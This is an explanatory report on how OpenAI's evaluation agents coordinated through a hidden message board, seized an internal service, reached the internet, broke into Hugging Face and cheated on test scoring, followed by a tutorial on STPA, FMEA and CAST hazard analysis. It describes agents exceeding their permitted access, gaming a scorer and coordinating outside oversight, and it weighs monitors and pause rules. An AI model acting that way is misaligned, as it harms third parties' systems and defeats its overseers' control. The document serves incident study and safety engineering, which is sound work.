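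OpenAI now relies on internal channels for raising concerns and on rules about sensitive information instead of non-disparagement agreements. The law also protects some disclosures to authorities. Former employees may now publicly call the company careless, which is an improvement, but the information rules can still limit their use of the evidence that would make such criticism convincing. Rules of this kind were central to the 2026 dismissals. A narrow confidentiality rule specifies what information is protected and whom employees may tell about a safety problem. A rule without those limits can discourage much of the same speech as a ban on disparagement.

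### When secrecy is justified

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information private. Publishing a security flaw before engineers have fixed it helps attackers. The recording device in OpenAI's conference room suggests that somebody was trying to obtain the company's secrets. Logs of what a model did can contain users' private conversations. An employer also owes some discretion to the people it dismisses, so OpenAI may have details it has not disclosed.

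Speaking early is also risky. Cruise's "complete stop" line was an honest mistake when staff drafted it, three hours after the crash. A company will make fewer such mistakes if it checks the facts before speaking, and it can correct any it has already made.

These reasons usually justify limiting what a company tells, to whom and for how long, but seldom justify telling nobody. Vogt reportedly wanted a shorter video because the woman's injuries were disturbing. That was a decent reason to cut the footage, but not to leave out the fact that the car then dragged her about 20 feet. Similarly, the need to keep a security flaw secret ends soon after users have installed the fix.

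Cruise's head of communications argued in an internal message that the company had told its regulators everything and had no obligation to tell the press. But several regulators had not learned about the dragging from Cruise's briefings. There is some reason to tell regulators more than the press, because they can examine sensitive material in confidence, but a company with no duty to inform the press is still not entitled to keep giving it a false statement.

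After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records. This allowed outsiders to check the company's account without the company publishing everything in its logs. The arrangement depends on employees who can explain the records, and OpenAI has since dismissed the one who served as the investigators' technical contact.

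## Why did OpenAI not stop its agents before they broke into Hugging Face?

OpenAI staff noticed signs of trouble three times in the seven weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, on-call staff traced an alert to an evaluation and advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI then paused several evaluations but restarted its cybersecurity tests two days later. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from the restarted runs.

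*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that calling the agents "rogue" draws attention away from management's decisions. It warns that an inquiry confined to the models' behaviour could help the company defend itself. The main independent investigation, by METR and Redwood Research, has this limit, since it studied the agents under an agreement with OpenAI that excluded the company's safeguards and its own investigation. Most of what outsiders know about the staff's decisions therefore comes from OpenAI.

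### The timeline

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before the break-in began | Days before the alert that led to its discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees message board activity and forbidden internet access | 46 | 54 |
| 27 June | On-call staff trace an alert to an evaluation and advise that it need not stop | 14 | 22 |
| 5 July | Responders take a compromised service offline | 6 | 14 |
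| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume | 4 | 12 |
| 11 July | Agents begin to compromise Hugging Face's systems | 0 | 8 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts the agents out | – | 6 |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate | – | 0 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face | – | – |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement publicly | – | – |

OpenAI had some knowledge of the problem for 54 days, from the first observation to the alert, without understanding it. The attack on Hugging Face had not begun in May, so OpenAI did not ignore a known attack for all 54 days. The 14 days between the on-call staff's advice and the break-in matter more for prevention.

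### Late May

Agents had been leaving files on OpenAI's shared package service since at least 20 April, about three weeks before the first message board post. By 26 May they had found a way to reach the internet through the service. Around that time, an internal team noticed some of this activity, according to OpenAI's technical report.

OpenAI did not name the team in the report or say what the team believed was happening or whom it told. The team, or whoever ran the training, could presumably have stopped the run or asked for the service to be closed. But the team had seen only one agent using the board, along with some cases of forbidden access, and may have thought this was a quirk of one experiment. It did not know how many agents were involved and, as far as the published account shows, had no rule about when to report such behaviour.

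Late May was probably the most useful time to act. The research model behind most of the break-in was being trained while the board and the internet connection were available, and its training rewarded this kind of behaviour. Staff could still stop an attack later, but it was harder to keep the model from learning the behaviour.

### 27 June

On the evening of 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and to move around the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

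These responders knew much more than the team did in May. They had found the right evaluation and the board, and could at least have recommended a stop. They apparently did not know that the agents had administrator access, because OpenAI reports first finding evidence of it on 5 July. It is also unclear whether anyone had told them about the May observation.

OpenAI has not published the responders' reasons. Finding the cause may have reassured them. ExploitGym tests whether models can attack software, so a responder would expect signs of an attack, and an alert caused by an authorised test often needs no further action. But OpenAI had authorised each agent to attack its assigned target while working alone. The agents could leave each other messages, so they were no longer isolated, and the test's safety depended on isolation.

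Stopping one evaluation would probably have been a small loss compared with the risk. Instead, the agents kept their access for more than a week, until their activity overloaded the package service late on 4 July.

### The repair and the restart

On 5 July, responders investigating the outage found user accounts that nobody at OpenAI had authorised and other evidence that agents controlled the service. They took it offline that day, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt copy was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after they identified the unusual activity. OpenAI also told JFrog, the service's developer, about the flaw the agents had used.

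This was a quick and competent software repair, but OpenAI states that the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Yet on-call staff had found the board eight days earlier, and the internal team had seen activity on it about 40 days earlier.

The leaders therefore acted on a wrong process model. They seem to have believed that agents had exploited a flaw and that fixing it would solve the problem. But agents that were still stuck on their tasks looked for another route. The rebuild also cleared the message board, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges, which removed a visible sign of the problem. Responders had preserved the old storage, so somebody could perhaps have read the messages before the restart.

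OpenAI approved the restart on 7 July, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Researchers then launched at least tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for several days. The earliest runs that METR examined began at about 21:00 UTC. By 00:06 on 8 July, roughly three hours later, agents had reached the internet again.

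Whoever approved the restart would get little feedback on what the agents did next. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read the chain of thought in many of its advanced training runs and in most of its employees' use of coding agents, but it did not run them on these evaluations.

The restart is the decision before the break-in that is easiest to criticise without hindsight, because OpenAI already knew that agents in an evaluation had taken control of an internal service. It could have restarted with a few agents, extended its existing monitoring to them, or kept the package service disconnected until somebody understood why they had attacked it. OpenAI cut these workloads off from the service on 20 July and later removed it from their environment, so at least the last option was feasible, though it would have slowed the tests because some tasks needed the software.

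OpenAI paused evaluations in July but restarted them without understanding the agents' behaviour, so stopping the evaluation on 27 June might not have been enough to prevent the attack. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026) overstates what OpenAI wrote. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its blog post of the same day, it wrote that they "should have", which is a stronger admission but still doesn't claim that an earlier response would have prevented the attack.

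### The break-in

Agents set up the main message board at about 23:00 UTC on 8 July. In the board's first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages by METR's count, or more than six a minute. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse this material, and some of those agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for a time. The totals are estimates, but small errors would not change the conclusion that no human supervisor could have followed the board by reading it message by message.

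In its first announcement, OpenAI said the agents were trying to obtain test solutions. METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym would score them. Many had already obtained a correct answer by cheating, but they believed the scorer would check their method and reject it. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not check the method, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

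OpenAI has not described any decision its staff made about these agents between 8 and 13 July. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks some outside process ended their runs but does not know what it was. Hugging Face ended the attack on 13 July by shutting out the remaining agents, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

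### Discovery and disclosure

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) described OpenAI's officials as "caught unaware". That seems true of the people who contacted Hugging Face, but other staff had known about some of the agents' behaviour since May.

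The alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July was about OpenAI's own systems, which agents were still attacking. So OpenAI discovered its part in the break-in because the agents continued to misbehave for six days after Hugging Face had shut them out. It might have learned of it anyway, since Hugging Face's investigators had found the address of OpenAI's package service.

Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In the meantime, agents gained further control of OpenAI's research systems and read 956 stored secrets. The Next Web noted that these included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, contacted the company and confirmed the connection. OpenAI took about a day to establish the connection and another to tell the public.

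When OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July, it called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident" and said its own security team had discovered the activity. It did not mention the observation in May, the advice of 27 June or the compromise found on 5 July. The findings were preliminary, and the company may not yet have connected these events, but readers would have thought that the first warning came after the attack.

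### Was it a new kind of event?

One explanation is that OpenAI's staff did not recognise the danger because it fitted no existing category. OpenAI writes that agents can behave in new ways that do not fit neatly into traditional safety or security incidents. It calls the break-in the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a later OpenAI summary, says the company first understood the break-in "primarily as a security issue" and only later as a result of how its models pursued hard tasks.

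This fits the events of 5 July, when responders treated the compromise as a security problem. The standard remedy for such a problem is to fix the vulnerability, replace stolen credentials and tell the supplier. Specialists in model behaviour might have asked whether the agents would try again, but OpenAI has not said whether any took part in the response.

Novelty explains less about the other decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated 28 May, already covered loss of control and incident response, and the company also had a response plan for AI safety incidents. An engineer on night duty may not recognise an incident just because a document names its category, but the responders on 27 June did recognise the message board. Unauthorised administrator access is also a serious incident under any ordinary security policy. OpenAI would hardly have given a human intruder a new account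 two days after they took over the service, but it allowed agents back because it thought of them as part of a test.

### Was there pressure to keep testing?

Another explanation is that staff kept the evaluations running because the company wanted results quickly. The best evidence for this is how executives replied, months earlier, to two employees who had asked for better monitoring. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, takes the reply as proof that a greedy company made a bad choice, and calls for new management. The speed of the restart and the number of agents launched are also consistent with pressure to get results quickly.

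There is no public evidence that anyone mentioned a deadline on 27 June or 7 July. The emails show what executives thought about monitoring in general, but not whether the on-call staff knew their views. The research model that did most of the damage was never meant for release, so no launch depended on it directly. However, the same evaluation also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. OpenAI did accept a short interruption after 5 July, which suggests that it did not always put testing first.

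Some pressure could also have come from safety work, since a long halt would have delayed OpenAI in learning which safeguards its models needed. An engineer could reasonably have wanted the results soon without thinking about sales.

### Was it unclear who could stop the agents?

The remaining explanation is that nobody had clear authority to stop the evaluation, or that those who did were unaware they were expected to use it. After the break-in, OpenAI promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. This promise suggests that the earlier rules were unclear, though a company might also tighten adequate rules after a scandal.

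OpenAI's wording about 27 June supports the same conclusion. The Next Web reported that on-call staff "decided" the evaluation did not need to stop, but OpenAI wrote that they "advised" this. If they only gave advice, someone else was responsible for the decision, and OpenAI has not said who that was or whether that person ever considered it. OpenAI also has not named anyone who approved the restart.

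Staff could stop some things, and they took the package service offline within hours on 5 July. On 20 July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described how the company had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it behaved unexpectedly. So OpenAI was able and willing to pause a model's use when the right people recognised a problem. These cases do not show whether an on-call engineer could halt a research team's evaluation.

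Staff may also have lacked the means to stop every agent quickly. After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI did not fully block new ExploitGym runs until 20 July. It reported that it had shut down all work with the family of research models by 23 July, but on 29 July it found another version still in use and shut it down. In August, it was still building a tool to find and halt evaluations across the company. An engineer with full authority on 27 June might therefore have struggled to stop every agent at once, though ending the run behind the alert should have been easier.

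There is no public record of anyone trying to stop the agents before 5 July and being refused. The clearest failure is that separate groups each held part of the information and nobody was required to combine it. Unclear responsibility explains this better than novelty or pressure, because a named owner could have linked the observation in May to the alert in June and the outage in July. Novelty probably made each warning easier to misread. Pressure is a plausible reason for the quick restart, but the evidence is indirect.

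Much of this uncertainty exists because OpenAI has published little about what its staff were thinking when they acted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially no reasoning from employees. The on-call notes from 27 June, any message the internal team sent in May and the approval for the restart would do most to settle the question. If the notes mention a schedule, pressure becomes a much more likely explanation. If they show a responder asking who was allowed to end the run, the main problem was unclear authority.

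### What OpenAI changed

In August, OpenAI said it had connected its expanded monitoring to a system that notifies security and research staff. It aims to notify them within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and the people paged are allowed to end the experiment. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

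The pause rule may be the most important of these changes. On 27 June, people investigated an alert from a tool and understood much of what had happened, so a faster notification would have made little difference. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false, which was impossible because it was genuine. If the alert had counted as severe, they would have been expected to pause the evaluation even if they thought it harmless.

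The rule would also have helped on 19 July. A pause within 30 minutes of the alert would have come by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. But staff may take longer than 30 minutes, as they did when an agent reached a public chatbot in September.

False alarms will make the rule harder to follow. As a hypothetical example, suppose monitors check 50,000 runs a day and wrongly send a severe alert for one in 10,000. Staff would receive five false alarms a day, or about 150 a month. If there were also one real incident a month, a responder who dismissed every alert would be right more than 99% of the time but would miss the real incident. OpenAI has to keep false alarms rare enough for staff to investigate every alert properly.

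Even when followed perfectly, the new process allows up to an hour between the first sign of trouble and a pause, if a notification takes the full 30 minutes. On 11 July, the agents shared working credentials with each other only 26 minutes after they first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face. The new process therefore has to catch agents earlier, such as when they first set up a message board. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if the people it pages do not respond.

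OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". This is plausible because more than three days passed between the restart and the breach, and the agents discussed their plans openly in their chains of thought. A day would also have been plenty of time to stop them, even at the pace of 19 July.

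But OpenAI made this claim after studying the incident and using hindsight to make its monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour. Success on a case that developers have already studied is weak evidence of how a monitor will handle an unfamiliar one. The claim also covers only the page to staff, who would still have had to respond differently from how they did on 27 June. METR reported in October that testing had found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

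Other changes were still plans in August. OpenAI said it would define which behaviours staff must escalate and which teams must join the response. It also promised to set out decision rights, which are rules for who may approve, pause, stop or restart an activity. These would cover isolating systems, telling affected parties and approving a return to normal work. The power to approve a return to normal work matters most here, because OpenAI stopped its evaluations before the break-in but restarted them too soon.

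OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, went further and proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. This would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. As worded, the proposal covers training runs, but the runs restarted on 7 July were evaluations.

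OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of automated checks followed by a human response, so people still make the final judgement. The observation in May came from staff rather than an alarm, so better monitors alone would not have brought it to the leaders who needed it. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that by mid-September the company was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues.

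## How is a hazard analysis of a development process carried out?

OpenAI made most of these changes after the break-in exposed what was missing. Engineers use hazard analysis to look for such gaps before anything goes wrong. STPA is suited to analysing company decisions because its users examine a manager's approval and a program's output in the same way. PHASE adapts STPA to AI.

### An example: changing a reward

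Suppose a company trains a coding agent by reinforcement learning on 50,000 tasks. The agent earns one point for completing a task and half a point for stopping and explaining why it can't finish. Customers complain that it gives up too easily, so the team that designs the reward proposes to remove the half point.

The proposal to give an agent half a point for stopping makes sense for ordinary tasks. If the agent's attempts at a hard task succeed 30% of the time, trying earns 0.3 points on average and stopping earns 0.5, so the agent learns to stop. Without the half point, stopping earns nothing, so it learns to try.

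But the team that supplies the tasks has deliberately blocked 1,000 of them, for instance by locking a file that the agent has no permission to open. The reward team does not know about these tasks, which are meant to teach the agent to stop and report the block. The grader checks only whether the agent completed the task. Suppose the agent can get round a block in 10% of attempts, which earns 0.1 points on average. That is much less than the half point it got for stopping under the old reward, but the new reward gives nothing for stopping, so training now teaches the agent to get round blocks.

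### Step 1: losses, boundary and hazards

Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing the system's stakeholders, asking what each one values, and restating each value as a loss. Analysts leave causes such as "human error" off the list, because naming them this early would narrow the search.

The analysts then draw a boundary around the parts of the system that its designers can control, and look for hazards inside that boundary. For a nuclear plant, the hazard is the release of radioactive material, because the engineers can control the release but not the wind. Similarly, an AI company can control what kind of agent it trains, but not how well other firms protect their computers.

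A hazard also has to be a state that nobody wants. An aircraft in flight could crash, but preventing flight would defeat the purpose of building aircraft. Similarly, "the agent can use a computer" is not a useful hazard for a coding agent.

Analysts invert each hazard to get a constraint, a condition the system must satisfy. They write another constraint for what must happen if the hazard arises anyway. Neither constraint should name a solution, such as a particular monitor, because that could rule out a better one.

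| Item | In the example |
|---|---|
| Loss (L-1) | The agent enters or damages someone's computer systems without permission |
| Hazard (H-1) | The company trains or runs an agent that gets round access restrictions to finish its tasks |
| Constraint on the hazard | The company must not train or run such an agent |
| Constraint if the hazard occurs | The company must detect it and keep the agent away from other people's systems |

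PHASE has analysts look for more kinds of loss. Rismani and colleagues sort losses into physical harm, poor performance (including lost time, money or reputation) and harm to people's rights and social interests, such as privacy. For text-to-image generators, they listed losses of creativity and diversity. Analysts of the coding agent might add customers' loss of control over their files. No method can force a company to list every loss, but other people can see what is missing from a written list.

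In PHASE, Rismani and colleagues also move the boundary of the analysis from the model to the processes of making and using it. Developers choose the data and the reward but cannot directly set what a model learns, so a boundary around the model alone would enclose little that they control. In the example, the analysis starts with the proposal to change the reward and ends with employees' use of the trained agent. Customers' use would need a separate analysis.

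The STPA handbook already lets analysts include any loss that somebody finds unacceptable, and it has a chapter on analysing organisations, so these changes are only partly new. PHASE mainly reminds AI developers to use these options.

### Step 2: the control diagram

Next, the analysts draw a diagram of who controls what. Each controller sits above the thing it controls. Arrows pointing down show control actions, and arrows pointing up show feedback. A downward arrow means that the controller can give an instruction, which others may ignore or misunderstand.

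The PHASE guideline suggests starting with three or four controllers and four or five control actions, then adding detail. The example has five controllers and six control actions, which also fit in a table.

| Controller | Control action | Acts on | Feedback it now receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research lead | Approves a reward change | Reward team | Average score in a trial run |
| Research lead | Clears the agent for internal use | Employees who want to use it | Results of evaluations |
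| Reward team | Sets the points | Training program | Average score |
| Task team | Withdraws a task | Training program | Reports of broken tasks |
| Training program | Strengthens high-scoring behaviour | Agent | Score for each attempt |
| On-call engineer | Pauses a run | Training program | Alerts from a monitor |

Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the diagram can itself reveal a flaw, such as a controller without the feedback it needs. Here, the research lead decides based on an average in which blocked tasks count for only 2%. The reward team and the task team both shape what the agent learns, but neither hears from the other.

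The same part of an AI system may be a controller in one setting and controlled in another. In the sepsis case, if doctors are free to ignore the model's alarm, they are the controllers and the alarm is feedback. If the hospital requires doctors to act on the alarm, the alarm constrains them and belongs above them in the diagram. Rismani and colleagues drew both versions.

The monitor in the example could change roles too. At present it only alerts the engineer. If the company lets it pause runs by itself, it becomes a controller, and the analysts have to ask what would happen if it paused the wrong run. The agent also becomes a controller once employees let it edit the training code.

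### Step 3: unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard because it is missing, wrong, badly timed, or stopped too soon or applied too long. The analysts therefore ask four questions about every control action:

- Could it cause a hazard if the controller does not take it?
- Could it cause a hazard if the controller does take it?
- Could it cause a hazard if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order?
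- Could it cause a hazard if it stops too soon or goes on too long?

Six actions give 24 questions. The last question applies only to actions that continue over time. A pause does, because it lasts until somebody ends it. This is the complete row for pausing a run:

| Control action | Not taken | Taken | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
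| On-call engineer pauses a run | The engineer does not pause the run while the agent is earning points by getting round blocks [H-1] | The engineer pauses one run while another with the same reward continues [H-1] | The engineer pauses the run after employees have copied the agent for their own use [H-1] | The engineer ends the pause while the reward still favours getting round blocks [H-1] |

Each full entry has five parts: the controller, the type of error, the control action, the context and a link to the hazard. The context matters most because an action such as pausing a run is usually safe, and the context specifies when it is hazardous. It should describe the actual conditions rather than the controller's beliefs about them. An engineer's belief that an alert is false may explain why a run continues, but it belongs in the next step, which covers explanations.

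The remaining 20 questions cover the other five actions. The shortened answers describe the context in which each action would be unsafe.

| Control action | Not taken | Taken | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research lead approves the reward change | No hazard found, since the old reward stays | The tasks include blocked ones | The task team has not yet seen the proposal | The approval still stands when the company trains a stronger agent |
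| Research lead clears the agent for internal use | No hazard found, since nobody uses the agent | The agent gets round restrictions | Tests for this behaviour are unfinished | The clearance still stands after the agent has got round a restriction |
| Reward team sets the points | The program uses values left over from an experiment | Getting round a block earns more than stopping | Reviewers have already finished checking the run | Does not apply |
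| Task team withdraws a task | An accidental fault has made the task impossible | The task was teaching the agent to stop | The agent has already trained on a faulty task for days | Does not apply |
| Training program strengthens high-scoring behaviour | The agent stopped at a block and earned nothing | The agent got round a block | The monitor has not yet checked the attempt | The agent already completes every ordinary task |

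The last entry in the table is easy to overlook. Once the agent completes every ordinary task, most of what it can still learn comes from blocked tasks.

Of the 24 questions, 20 each produce an unsafe control action, two reveal no hazard and two do not apply. An entry stays on the list even if a safeguard might prevent the harm, because STPA is a worst-case method and the safeguard may fail. Negating each entry gives a rule for its controller. For example, the engineer must not end a pause while the reward still favours getting round blocks.

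Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe control action provably complete. This means that every unsafe control action fits under one of the types in the table, but analysts still have to identify each action themselves.

PHASE keeps the four questions and adds typical answers for AI. Unsafe control actions can come from malfunctions, poor design, misuse, or failures of communication between teams. Rismani and colleagues found 22 unsafe control actions when they analysed how developers prepare data for an image generator. Several involved a responsible-AI team that gave the product team its requirements too late or not at all.

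A study of an automatic insulin system also treated reward design as a control action. A badly designed reward could favour quick drops in blood sugar over the patient's long-term health. The fault would begin in a simulation, months or years before anyone used the pump.

### Step 4: loss scenarios and requirements

A loss scenario describes why an unsafe control action might happen and how it would lead to a loss. Analysts work backwards from the action to its possible causes. The controller may have broken down, followed a poor rule or obeyed a bad instruction from someone else. It may also have had a wrong process model because feedback was missing, late or misread.

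They must also ask why a correct action might have no effect. In an example from the handbook, an aircraft's computer signals the brakes to engage, but they don't because the braking system is already in a mode that bypasses the computer. Similarly, a training run won't stay paused if the software that restarts crashed runs also restarts paused ones.

In one loss scenario, the research lead approves the reward change because the average score rises in a trial run and the lead believes that the agent has become more persistent. The task team has never told the reward team about the blocked tasks, and no procedure requires the reward team to ask. After the approval, training strengthens the agent's attempts to get round blocks. Employees start using the agent, and when it lacks a password for another company's server, it gets in another way.

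A useful requirement needs a test and an owner. Here, the company could require that a model always receives more reward for stopping at a block than for getting round it. The head of the reward team would score 100 recorded attempts of each kind under any proposed reward, and could approve the proposal only if the lowest score for stopping was higher than the highest score for getting round a block.

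The proposed reward fails this test because stopping earns zero and getting round a block earns one. The old reward also fails. It gave half a point for stopping, so an agent that could get round blocks more than half the time would have learned to do so. The hazard therefore existed before the change, but it stayed hidden because the agent wasn't skilled enough to get round blocks that often.

The company can fix this by giving half a point for stopping on blocked tasks and nothing for finishing them. This doesn't penalise honest attempts, because nobody can finish a blocked task without doing something they aren't permitted to do. The reward team can still remove the half point for stopping on ordinary tasks.

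The repair does not help with restrictions that nobody has labelled. Suppose some ordinary tasks contain unlabelled restrictions, but the present agent never gets past one. Its attempts to do so all score zero, so training does not reinforce them, and the lead reasonably approves the reward. Six months later, another team uses the same reward to train a stronger agent, which gets past a restriction in one attempt in ten. Training makes this more common. The lead still believes the reward is safe because nobody is required to report that the model has changed.

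PHASE adds this kind of loss scenario, in which a model becomes too capable for its safeguards. The requirement could be that each approval covers only the pre-trained model named in it. The head of training infrastructure would test this by trying to start a practice run with the same reward but a different model. The training software must refuse to start the run.

The STPA handbook mentions decision rules that become inadequate as conditions change. Rismani and colleagues argue that analysts have typically applied STPA to systems with fixed capabilities, so they would not usually look for this. The reminder to check is useful because a new model can leave every box and arrow in the diagram unchanged. But their guideline does not explain in detail how to write requirements, so a company has to add that part itself.

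### The same change under Failure Mode and Effects Analysis

Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) has been in use since the 1940s. Analysts list the parts of a system and ask how each could fail and what would follow. In a common version, they score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it is likely to happen) and detection, where 10 means the failure is very hard to notice. They multiply the three scores and address the failures with the highest products first.

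With invented scores, an FMEA of the reward change might begin like this:

| Part | Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | Crashes and records a pass | 8 | 3 | 6 | 144 |
| Monitor | Loses records when overloaded | 7 | 4 | 3 | 84 |
| Reward program | Adds the point twice | 4 | 2 | 2 | 16 |

The analysis identifies a real hazard, because training can teach the agent to crash the grader if a crash counts as a pass. The company could add an automatic test that crashes the grader on purpose and checks the recorded score. If the test lowers the detection score from 6 to 2, the product falls from 144 to 48.

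The blocked tasks do not appear in the table because they have not failed; they stop the agent as their designers intended. The hazard comes from combining these tasks with a grader that correctly reports completed tasks and a reward program that awards the specified points.

A good analyst could still add a row saying that the reward favours getting round blocks. With scores of 9, 7 and 8, its product would be 504, far above the other rows. But the analyst would first have to notice how the reward and the blocked tasks interact, and a list of separate parts gives little help with that. In STPA, the question about approving the change leads the team to that interaction more directly, if somebody on the team knows about the blocked tasks.

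Multiplying the scores can also produce a misleading ranking. A minor failure with scores of 4, 5 and 4 comes to 80 and ranks above a catastrophic one with scores of 10, 2 and 3, which comes to 60. The occurrence score is little more than a guess for behaviour that no model has yet shown.

STPA avoids such guesses by leaving likelihood out, but it gives the company little guidance on which of the 20 unsafe control actions to tackle first. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking them by the losses they could cause, which does not help in the example because all 20 lead to the same loss. A company short of time could start with requirements that each address several unsafe control actions, such as the rule on how the reward scores blocked tasks.

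### CAST, for accidents that have happened

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) applies the same ideas to a past accident. Investigators start with the physical events and ask which controls should have prevented them. They then work up through the organisation, adding each controller that helps explain why the controls below it were inadequate. For each controller, they record its safety responsibilities, unsafe control actions and mistaken beliefs, and the circumstances in which it acted.

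MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* works through the 2006 crash of Comair Flight 5191 at Lexington, Kentucky, using an analysis by Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot. No part of the aircraft failed. The crew took off from runway 26, which was too short for the aircraft, instead of runway 22.

The pilots believed they were on the right runway. It was dark, they were short of sleep, and the two runways looked similar from where they were waiting. Their chart did not show that the taxi route had changed during construction work. They had also broken a rule by chatting for 40 seconds when they should have discussed only the flight.

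An investigation that examined only the pilots would have missed a gap between two organisations. The airport had faxed a local notice to Comair, but the airline did not include it with the flight papers because it relied on the control tower's recorded broadcast for such notices, and the tower did not broadcast all of them. One controller was handling both the tower and the radar, although managers had said, only verbally, that the two jobs should be done by two people. The airport believed that following federal guidelines was enough, and it had passed its last three inspections with full marks.

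Investigators using CAST assume that nobody comes to work to do a bad job, and they ask why each decision made sense at the time. This guards against hindsight bias, but it also makes CAST unsuitable for determining guilt. MIT OpenCourseWare leaves blame to the courts, which would have to decide, for example, whether somebody meant to mislead a regulator.

If the coding agent broke into another company's server, a CAST investigator would record that the research lead was responsible for approving only safe rewards and had approved this one. The investigator would also record that the lead believed the agent had merely become more persistent, had seen only an average score, and was under pressure from customers' complaints. A finding of "careless approval" would leave out the parts the company can fix. An investigator could ask the same questions about the OpenAI staff who advised against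 stopping an evaluation on 27 June.

The choice of method depends mainly on timing. STPA is for a new process or a planned change, ideally before anyone has committed to a design. FMEA is useful once the design is detailed enough to list its parts, and it suits graders, monitors and hardware. CAST is for accidents and near misses. Its findings should go back into the STPA, because an accident often reveals a controller or a line of feedback that the diagram left out.

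### People, documents and interviews

Leveson and Thomas recommend a small team of people with different expertise, led by a facilitator who knows the method. They prefer the project's own engineers to a separate safety group, because the engineers can use the results while still making decisions. But designers may defend their work or insist that a hazard is impossible. Testers often make good team members because they are used to doubting other people's assumptions.

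For the reward change, the team would need someone from each group in the control diagram, plus people who know the company's security and evaluations. PHASE also includes people who can speak for those the system affects, particularly when the team is choosing which losses to consider. A second group could repeat the analysis independently, since analysts with different backgrounds notice different things.

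The team should collect the written proposal, the code that calculates the reward, the task specification, the on-call rules, the monitor's alert settings and earlier incident reports. Documents describe only how people are supposed to work, so the team also needs to interview them. It can ask each controller what they are allowed to do, what they look at before doing it, and what they assume someone else has already checked. The last question would probably have uncovered the blocked tasks. Several people should then review the diagram, because each may know only part of the process.

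The work can take a few hours or several weeks. Leveson and Thomas describe an analysis of an automated manufacturing system by eight people, seven of whom had never used STPA. The analysis took three weeks and about 300 hours of work in total. The whole group met only twice, for less than three hours each time, and the facilitator did the rest alone or with individual experts. For the image generators, the lead analyst spent 10 to 12 hours on the STPA steps for each of three boundaries. The project also involved eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people.

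### When to repeat the analysis

Rismani and colleagues advise updating the analysis as the system changes, especially when the control diagram changes. A reorganisation, a new supplier of tasks or a monitor with the power to pause runs would each be a reason to update it. A much more capable model would also be a reason, even if the diagram stays the same, as would any incident that the analysis did not anticipate.

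A company that changes its rewards every week cannot repeat the whole analysis each time. At 300 hours per analysis, 50 changes a year would take 15,000 hours, the full-time work of about nine people. A more practical approach would be to analyse the process for changing rewards once and then check each proposal against the resulting requirements. If each check took two hours, the first year would take 400 hours, including the initial analysis. The analysts should return to the full method when a proposal does not fit the process they studied, for example because it lets the agent grade its own work.

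### What a poor analysis looks like

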